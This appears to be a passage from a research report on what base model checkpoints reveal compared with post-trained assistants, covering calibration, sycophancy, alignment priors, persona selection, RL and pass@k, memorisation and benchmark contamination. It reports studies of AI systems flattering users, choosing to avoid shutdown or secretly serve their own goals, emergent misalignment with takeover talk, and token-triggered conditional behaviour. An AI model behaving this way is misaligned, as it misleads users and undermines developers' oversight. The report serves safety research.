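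The researchers gave each model a transcript and recorded the probability it assigned to what the participant did next. They compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values. On average, the base models predicted people better than the instruction-tuned versions (d = 0.11), reasoning models (d = 0.14) and models with added vision (d = 0.07).

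These effects are small by a common convention, which counts even a d of 0.2 as small. But the base model did better in almost every direct comparison, and the gap has grown. For Qwen's instruction-tuned models, the gap was 0.02 in the second generation, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period.

Post-trained models may match human behavior less closely partly because their answers are more predictable and so miss the variety in what people do. That can't be the whole explanation, because their single most probable answer also matched the human one less often than the base models' did. The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may remove the human errors and rules of thumb that a base model has learned to predict.

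Further training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on human responses from such experiments, predicted behaviour in new tasks better than it did before fine-tuning, with an average d of 0.28. The loss seems to come from what developers currently train models to do. Auditors can better simulate how people might respond to something with a base model, but that accuracy doesn't show that the model is safe to deploy.

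### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives a probability of 90%, about nine in ten should be correct. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by the model's confidence, usually ten, and compare each group's average confidence with the share that was correct:

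ECE = Σ (group size / total) · |share correct − average confidence|

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. If a model gave all its answers a probability of 90% and only 70% were correct, it would score 0.2.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured calibration error on MMLU for six matched pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They ran each post-trained model with and without its chat template. On average, the error was about 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models in plain text and 0.22 with the template. Most of the increase came from post-training rather than the template, though post-training also made the models somewhat more accurate.

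The template matters partly because post-trained models favour their own answers. The researchers found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Preference training is another likely cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models tend to score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct.

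Other studies found the same pattern. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured calibration errors on MMLU-Pro of 0.02 to 0.07 for seven base models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and 0.33 to 0.66 for their instruct versions. *BaseCal* (2026) found that base models' calibration advantage persists when models answer in their own words, in all three families it tested.

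The advantage has limits. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), base models are well calibrated on mathematics when they answer immediately, but not when they reason step by step first. An auditor also can't simply use a base model to check how reliable an assistant's answers are. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this on five pairs of Qwen3 base and assistant models, using the base model's probability for the assistant's answer as the measure of confidence. This worked poorly compared with asking the assistant the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agreed.

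### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when this makes its answers less accurate. Many researchers blame preference training, since people tend to reward answers that agree with them. Whether base models are less sycophantic has been disputed since 2022, when researchers at Anthropic reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions.

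The blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of those tests on OpenAI's models in 2023 and got a different result. In *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, where 50% would be neutral. A small change to the prompt moved these figures by at most three points. Some of OpenAI's post-trained models from the same period agreed more than 90% of the time. One suggested explanation was that Anthropic's "pretrained" model had already been trained to imitate a polite assistant.

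Newer tests show that the answer depends on the kind of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on checkpoints from SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, all small open models. These are the averages over the three:

| Test | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 93% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 78% |
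| Drops a correct answer when the user argues against it | 68% | 55% | 52% |

The final models were more sycophantic than the base models on the first two tests and less so on the third. Most of the change appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, so preference training doesn't seem to be the main cause in these models. Yang and colleagues add that AI models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Preference training may therefore have contributed indirectly.

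The base models' scores are also less certain than the other models' scores. The researchers had to filter out malformed replies, and for the test on personal matters, the table counts only coherent replies from the base models. Without that filter, the base models would have looked even less sycophantic, because an incoherent reply can look non-sycophantic just as an off-topic reply can look safe.

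Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by separating how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They gave 13 checkpoints multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Each model's lead is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the suggested one:

lead = log (p(own answer) / p(suggested answer))

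The push is how much the sentence reduces this lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.50 and the user's suggested answer a probability of 0.25. The difference in log probability is log 2, or about 0.7, so the model changes its answer if the user's claim shifts that difference by 1 toward the suggestion. For a post-trained model with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, the difference is about 4.6, so the same shift doesn't change its answer. The post-trained model looks less sycophantic even though the user's claim shifted this difference equally in both models.

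Every base model in the study deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Post-training mostly kept this ranking and made the models much harder to sway with such claims. But when the user objected after an answer, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers. Post-trained models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

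This seems to conflict with the third test by Yang and colleagues, in which base models gave up correct answers more often than their descendants. But Yao and colleagues used multiple choice and an objection without reasons, while Yang and colleagues used free-form answers and rebuttals with arguments and citations. A base model may give way to what looks like evidence and still resist a bare objection. Its free-form answers may also change for no particular reason. Yao and colleagues mention another study in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave way to a bare objection about half the time, so the result may not hold for every model.

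*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how preference training can increase sycophancy. This happens if agreeable answers are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward responses, because training makes those responses more likely. On this account, the base model's mix of answers affects how sycophantic the assistant becomes, even if the base model rarely produces flattery.

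The table lists each property and the evidence for it. The base model is at least partly better in the last three rows.

| Property | In a base model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | Weak, varies with the prompt | 21% for Llama-3.1-8B, 98% for its Instruct version (Du and colleagues); 48% and 90% on average in the 2024 tests |
| Puts the system prompt above the user | Probably lacking | Scores cover post-trained models; Llama 3.1 70B averaged 14–17 out of 100 (*IHEval*) |
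| Keeps one identity | Lacking; the prompt sets it | No direct rate; base models often invented new questions (Yang and colleagues) |
| Stops at the end of a turn | Weak | Correct answers that ran on into other text (*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*) |
| Avoids toxic or private text | Lacking, apart from data filtering | No single rate; depends on the prompt and the data |
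| Predicts human behaviour | Slightly better | d = 0.11 over instruction-tuned models, 0.14 over reasoning models (Binz and colleagues) |
| Calibration | Better, except with step-by-step reasoning | Error of about 0.06, against 0.22 after post-training (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) |
| Resists sycophancy | Mixed | Less flattery (Yang and colleagues); mostly holds firm against a bare objection but defers to claims in the prompt (Yao and colleagues) |

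## Does a base checkpoint predict how the finished assistant will behave?

A base checkpoint only partly predicts how the finished assistant will behave. Large differences between base models in how often they choose harmful actions tend to survive post-training, but small ones can disappear or reverse. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, sampling a base model many times gives a rough idea of which problems its post-trained version will solve. Sampling is much less informative about long tasks that involve tools.

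### The alignment prior

Tice and colleagues define a base model's alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour it draws on when prompted to act as a given character, such as an AI assistant. This is broader than a refusal rate because it covers what the character does on its own initiative as well as what it agrees to do for a user.

To find out how training text shapes this prior, they compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training, and the mixes differed only in what they contained about AI:

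- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text, including whatever it says about AI.
- For the filtered model, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove most discussion of AI. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, some of it harmless.
- The misalignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems take harmful actions.
- The alignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face the same choices and act well.

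The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the model's own. The harmful option always offers something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 article-sourced questions but not those in the 1,503 textbook-sourced questions, so the textbook-sourced questions test whether an effect spreads to new situations.

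On the article-sourced questions, the unfiltered base model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, the filtered one 31%, the misalignment model 51% and the alignment model 9%. On the textbook-sourced questions, the rates were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, in the same order. Compared with the unfiltered model, the good examples greatly reduced harmful choices, and this effect carried over to new situations. The bad examples increased harmful choices slightly, and only on the article-sourced questions.

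A model that picked at random would choose the harmful action half the time. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that, so it may reflect a weak grasp of the questions more than an inclination to do harm. The alignment model's 9% is harder to explain by chance, since that model picked the better option 91% of the time.

### What survives post-training

The researchers then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and tested them with several system prompts. When the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant (the HHH prompt), the alignment model chose the harmful action 9% of the time and the unfiltered model 34%. Because the later training was the same, this gap must come from the earlier text.

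The misalignment model was the worst of the four as a base model, yet after post-training it scored 21%, better than both the unfiltered model and the filtered one (28%). An auditor who ranked the four base checkpoints would have picked the wrong model as the most dangerous. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour represents that behaviour more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress.

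The timing of the documents also matters. The researchers trained further models with the synthetic text added only during mid-training, or only in a final stage of one billion tokens. The table gives the share of harmful choices.

| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions, HHH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
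| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples in mid-training only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned examples in the final stage only | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned examples in mid-training only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Aligned examples in the final stage only | 1% | 1% | 9% |

When the misaligned examples came late, the post-trained model did end up worse than the unfiltered one. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between base and post-trained scores on article questions is 0.86 (1 would mean the order stayed the same). That is fairly strong, but the researchers built these models to differ widely. Two ordinary base models might differ by only a few points, and the reversal between 45% and 51% shows that a gap of that size predicts little.

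Post-training also narrowed the range of scores, from 1–74% for the base models to 9–43% for the post-trained ones. Some models got worse. For example, the model with aligned examples in the final stage went from 1% to 15% without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about users' harmful requests, whereas the test was about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models in personality traits such as narcissism, which they measured with a separate questionnaire.

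It also matters when the developer saved the checkpoint. In these experiments, the base models usually reached their final scores early in mid-training, and the misalignment model's rate fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps for reasons the researchers could not explain. Some of these changes may come from the multiple-choice questions in the mid-training data, which taught the models the format of the test. Whatever the cause, a checkpoint from before mid-training, such as TrueBase, is probably a worse guide to the finished assistant's dispositions than one from the end of mid-training.

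The study has other limits. Choosing between A and B is very different from acting in the world, and the models were too weak for tests with tools or long documents. All of them were the same size, each came from a single training run, and none was trained with reinforcement learning. The answers also depended on the system prompt. The post-trained unfiltered model chose the harmful action 35% of the time with no system prompt and 41% with the prompt "You are an AI assistant." Meta's Llama 2 7B, which the researchers tested for comparison, chose it 44% of the time with no system prompt and 19% with the HHH prompt. That change is bigger than most of the differences between the post-trained models in the table.

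### Behaviour that appears only under a condition

Mid-training can also teach a base model how an assistant should behave in situations it will only encounter later. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, despite having trained on no examples of Pangolin doing so.

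O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to use this effect for safety. They started from the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter model, and added a new token to its vocabulary to name a "quarantine" mode. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behave badly in that mode and behave well otherwise, mixed with an equal amount of the model's earlier training data. After that, they gave it ordinary chat training that never mentioned the token. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt stating that the model was in quarantine mode.

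The model was meant to treat the bad advice as part of the mode and behave normally elsewhere. This partly worked. In tests without the token, the model trained on the broadest set of documents gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same system prompts but no special mid-training. On six other tests of misaligned behaviour, the two models averaged 17% and 41%, respectively. Harmless habits in the same fine-tuning data, such as answering in German or in capitals, still carried over.

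The method didn't work consistently on models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and prompts that resembled the quarantine prompt brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. A simpler method, inoculation prompting, worked at least as well. It tells the model during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice.

O'Brien and colleagues measured all of this after fine-tuning, so their results don't show what a test of the base checkpoint would have found. The effect, though, depended on associations from mid-training, which an auditor would have been unlikely to notice without using the token. A strange token in the vocabulary is a clue, but the vocabulary would look normal if a developer tied the same kind of rule to ordinary words.

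### Post-training as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model to explain why pretraining text still matters after post-training. They compare a base model to an author who can write many characters, because its training text contains the words of real people, fictional heroes and villains, and earlier chatbots. Post-training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, the response in each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and training makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would have given that response.

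Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a simplified version of the idea:

P(character | response) ∝ P(response | character) · P(character)

Suppose the base model's P(character), the weight it gives a character before post-training, is 95% for a careful engineer and 5% for a saboteur. The engineer would put an unrequested security flaw into a user's code in 1% of cases, and the saboteur in 60%. After one training example with such a flaw, the saboteur's weight rises to (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 76%. If the user had asked for flawed code as an exercise, both characters would probably have written it, and the weights would hardly change. Gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation, and a real model changes far more slowly, but the example shows why the outcome depends on both the base model and the post-training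 data.

The account helps explain a result known as emergent misalignment. When researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for, the model also began to talk about harming people and taking over the world. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code. We would expect both results if the training examples were evidence about a character.

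There is also evidence from the models' behaviour and internal workings. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so it probably comes from pretraining text. They also cite a study of GPT-4o, which found that a pattern of activity controlling emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Another study found a direction in models' activations that separates assistant-like characters from others, and found the same direction in the base models.

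*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can read emotional content from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of instruction-tuned ones. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after models were fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters, some of the characters' traits appeared in the Assistant. The second result is more informative, because the first shows only that the concepts exist before post-training. Post-training might still use them to build a character that wasn't in the training text.

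Marks and colleagues discuss several difficulties with their own account. Assistants make mistakes that hardly any human or fictional character would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or rejecting a sum and then accepting it in the next line. Meaningless strings of symbols can also make them comply with harmful requests. They answer that the model is still trying to portray the Assistant but lacks the skill to do it well, as an author may mistakenly give a character a false belief. That may be right, but it makes the account hard to test, because a lack of skill could explain almost any un-humanlike behaviour.

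Current tools for studying model internals may also be better at finding concepts that come from pretraining than ones that arise in post-training, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much carries over. It is also unclear whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an AI assistant does. The underlying model might have its own goals and play the Assistant only to achieve them. Studying the characters in a base model would then miss the main danger.

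The results from Tice and colleagues only partly fit the account. Marks and colleagues cite them as evidence that descriptions of malign AI in pretraining data make the finished assistant more malign. That is true of the models that trained on such descriptions late, but the model that trained on them throughout ended up better than the one trained on unfiltered data. Marks and colleagues also recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. Tice and colleagues tried such stories, but they worked much less well than documents about AI decisions in situations like those in the test. Many of the tokens in the stories went to plot and scenery, and a larger model might have learned more from them.

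If the account is broadly right, an auditor can use a base checkpoint to learn which characters the model can portray and which it tends to portray when the speaker in the prompt is an AI. To predict how the finished assistant will behave, the auditor would also need to know what the post-training data implies about the assistant's character.

### Sampling a base model many times

A base model often gets a hard problem wrong on the first try, even when it can solve it. Testers therefore let it try repeatedly and use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For each problem they generate n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is

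pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all wrong. With ten attempts and one correct answer, pass@1 is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1, and pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. Testers then average pass@k over the problems in a benchmark.

Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k for a large k measures how many problems it can solve at all. The two can rank the same models differently. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts, while its post-trained version solves six of them in 60% of its attempts and never solves the other four. The post-trained model has the higher pass@1, 36% against 5%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model will probably solve all ten, while the post-trained model will solve only six.

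### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that something like this happens in practice. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other researchers, or they themselves, had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on held-out competition mathematics as training went on:

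| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

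A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on an easier benchmark, and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024 after removing problems that were easy to guess. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers tested this on only two problems.

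The way these algorithms learn helps to explain the result. GRPO, a widely used one, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores every attempt by

A = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of a success among eight attempts, so training mostly strengthens what the base model already does fairly often.

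A model may be able to get past this limit by training on easier problems first, because it may then begin to succeed occasionally on harder ones and learn from those successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a training curriculum can take a model beyond what its base could do. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training or better exploration might do so.

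Other recent work supports parts of the original finding. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Alibaba uses the name Qwen3-14B for the post-trained model, so this result concerns additional reinforcement learning on an assistant. The code and image tests by Yue and colleagues also began from post-trained models, so the direct evidence about base checkpoints comes from their mathematics results.

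In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find which token choices accounted for the gain, they had the base model write the solutions but inserted the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

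The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. An auditor who tests a base model with one fixed prompt could therefore underestimate it considerably. The later tokens mattered more, but the base model could not supply them itself. Inserting its own most probable token at the same positions gave only a small part of the benefit.

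The researchers also tried to reproduce the gain without using the trained model, by sampling from the base model in a way that favours solutions it already considers probable. If reinforcement learning only made the model more consistent, this should have worked. It raised scores by 2 to 4 points on an easier benchmark but brought no consistent gain on AIME. So training had changed which step the model chose at certain points, even though the base model could write nearly everything that followed.

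The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues consider a problem within a model's reach if the model can solve it once in 256 attempts. That is reasonable when someone can easily check each answer, for example by running a program's tests. A person who can't tell which of the 256 answers is correct gets little from such a model, so for them the rise in pass@1 is a real gain in ability.

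A high pass@k on a base checkpoint is good evidence that post-training could produce a model that solves those problems regularly. A low pass@k is weaker evidence that it couldn't. Besides reinforcement learning, developers can use distillation, which means training a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raised scores at every number of attempts, and developers can easily include such solutions in supervised fine-tuning. The experiments also used fairly small models and short training runs, so it is uncertain whether the limit on reinforcement learning holds for the much longer runs behind today's leading assistants.

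### Why base models understate skill at long tasks

Yue and colleagues tested only tasks that a model completes in a single reply. An AI agent instead issues a command to a tool, waits for the result and uses it to choose its next action, perhaps for hundreds of steps. A base model is badly suited to this even if it has the skills the task requires. It may write the command in the wrong format, or keep generating text after the command and invent the tool's result.

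Small improvements in reliability also compound over many steps. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, independently, it completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Post-training that only made existing skills more reliable could therefore turn a model that practically never finishes into one that usually does. Repeated sampling wouldn't have revealed this in advance, since even 256 attempts at 80% per step would give less than a 1% chance of even one success. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

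Yue and colleagues suggest that training with many rounds of interaction may let a model learn from experiences that its pretraining text could not provide. If so, an agent could learn to do things that the base model could not.

TrueBase, an early checkpoint, also has an 8,192-token limit, which the record of a long task with tools can easily exceed. If TrueBase fails such a task, auditors can infer little about what Trinity-Large-Thinking can do. A test for dangerous capabilities would need a model that can at least follow instructions and use the tools.

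## What does a base checkpoint reveal about its training data?

A base checkpoint is better than a post-trained model for finding out what a model trained on. An auditor can sometimes show from the weights alone that a particular passage was in the training data, but needs the data itself to show that the passage was absent.

A base model's token probabilities reflect its training text fairly directly. Post-training shifts those probabilities, as Lin and colleagues found with Llama 2, and makes the model reply to text instead of continuing it. A chat model given the first half of a page from a novel may summarise it, comment on it or decline to reproduce the rest, so the auditor can't tell from the reply whether the weights encode the second half.

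### Memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if someone could reconstruct the passage from its weights. To test for this, an auditor takes 100 tokens of a known text and splits them into a prefix of 50 tokens and a suffix of 50. The auditor runs the whole passage through the model once and reads off the probability that it gave to each actual token of the suffix. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model, prompted with the prefix, would write the suffix exactly:

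p(suffix | prefix) = p(token 51 | tokens 1–50) · p(token 52 | tokens 1–51) · … · p(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. The number of samples n needed for a chance P of at least one exact copy is

n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

The value of n is about 135 for a 50% chance and about 580 for a 95% chance. A probability of 0.005 is very high for a text of this length. If the model gave each token a probability of 0.3, the whole text would have a probability of less than 1 in 10^26.

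The probability of the suffix is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes to them can change it a lot. If post-training lowered each token's probability from 0.90 to 0.85, the probability of the suffix would fall from about 1 in 190 to about 1 in 3,400. An auditor who tested only the chat model could then miss a passage that the base model had clearly memorised.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran this test on 200 books and 14 models, all of which continue text. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent and that several developers used for training. The researchers moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average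 of about 87% per token.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, the test succeeded on only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. But that model had memorised a few books almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. For two books, the table gives the share of the text that fell within at least one suffix above a given probability. All three models trained on both books.

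| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The researchers then had Llama 3.1 70B write out the Harry Potter book from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", always keeping the most probable continuations. The only other text they gave it was chapter headings. The result was nearly identical to the original, with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1.

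A capable model might conceivably predict a suffix that wasn't in its training data, so Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on text that the models couldn't have memorised. In books published after Llama 3.1 was trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations came near the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. For one book from Books3, the test found only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

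A high probability for a long and distinctive passage is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on it. It doesn't show which copy the model learned from, or that the rest of the book was in the data. A low probability shows very little, as the *Sandman Slim* example illustrates. The result also depends on prefix length. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

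### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a text was in the training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the text, which should be lower if the model trained on it. But any good model has a low loss on a list of page numbers or a sentence repeated four times, even if it never trained on them. Most tests therefore adjust for how predictable the text is. One compares the loss with the size of the text when compressed with zlib, a standard program. Another uses only the least probable tokens, on the assumption that an unfamiliar text will contain a few words to which the model gives a low probability.

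Researchers usually score these tests by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests for detecting training texts on OLMo 2, which has public training data and is the predecessor of Olmo 3. The study matched training texts and outside texts on wording and, where possible, on date and quality, and discarded outside texts that overlapped too much with the training data. A classifier given only the texts, without access to the model, scored 0.50, no better than chance, so the matching had worked. The best tests, including the zlib test, averaged an AUC of only 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text.

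Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many of them used older texts as the training examples and texts written after the model's cutoff as the non-training examples. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a program can do well on such a comparison without using the model, just by recognising newer writing. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their two sets, the AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

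Even a stronger test has limited accuracy. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on different random samples of web text. For any text, they could compare the target model's loss with the losses of models that had trained on that text and models that hadn't. When the target had gone through a realistic amount of data once, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55. Repetition made the test more accurate. The AUC was 0.74 for a small model that went through half of its data twice, compared with 0.62 for one that went through all of it once. This test would be too expensive to run on a model the size of Trinity Large because it would take many training runs.

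The signal is weak partly because a model typically trains on each text only once or a few times, among millions of others. Duplication also makes it harder to define whether a text was in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text from outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, while a paraphrase in the data may carry the same sensitive information in different words. An auditor who wants to know whether a model trained on someone's medical history may not care about the exact wording.

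Testing a whole collection is easier than testing a single text because many weak signals add up, as *Excess Separability* also explains. Suppose the texts a model trained on score 0.18 standard deviations higher on average than comparable texts it has never seen. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that is an AUC of 0.55, which is nearly useless for one text. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045, so the gap is four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. But a newspaper testing its archive this way would need 1,000 comparable articles that the model had certainly not seen. If these differed from the archive in date or style, the test would pick up that difference just as reliably.

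### Benchmark contamination

Benchmark contamination means that test questions were in the training data, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They first removed translation test examples that already overlapped with the training data, about 10% of the total. Then they resumed training from saved checkpoints with the remaining examples mixed in.

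BLEU scores how closely a translation matches a reference, from 0 to 100. When the training data contained the test sentences together with their translations, BLEU scores rose by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Including only the test sentences or only their translations had a small and inconsistent effect. On a newer translation test that was not in the training data, the gains were up to 26 points smaller.

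This suggests that an auditor could detect contamination by comparing a model's scores on an old test and a new one of the same kind, but that may not always work. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released a family of French and English models, including Garlic, a variant whose last stage of training deliberately included benchmark test sets. Garlic scored 65% on MMLU at 8 billion parameters and 80% at 24 billion, while the uncontaminated version scored 52% at both sizes. The 8-billion-parameter Garlic also scored up to 56% on CareQA, a healthcare test that was not in the training mix, compared with 39% for the uncontaminated version. Perhaps the model had learned facts or exam habits that carried over. Whatever the reason, a good score on a new benchmark doesn't rule out contamination on the old ones.

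Contamination can also happen by accident. Godey and colleagues searched the published training data of two OLMo generations for the exact text of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in the first generation's data and 24% in OLMo 2's. They suspect that the programs developers use to select high-quality web pages are partly responsible. When they hid 35 benchmark questions among nearly 100,000 web documents, the program used for OLMo 2 ranked all the MMLU questions in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% of pages would make leaked questions ranked that high about 20 times as common in the training data.

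The effect of the leaked questions on scores is harder to measure. OLMo 2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions that the search had found than on the others. But the 8-billion-parameter Garlic model had a gap of 8.5 points, even though its training data included the test set. The researchers suggest that Garlic memorised the leaked questions more easily because they had also appeared earlier in its training. The leaked questions may also be easier than the rest, and some matches were meaningless because the question was a stock phrase such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

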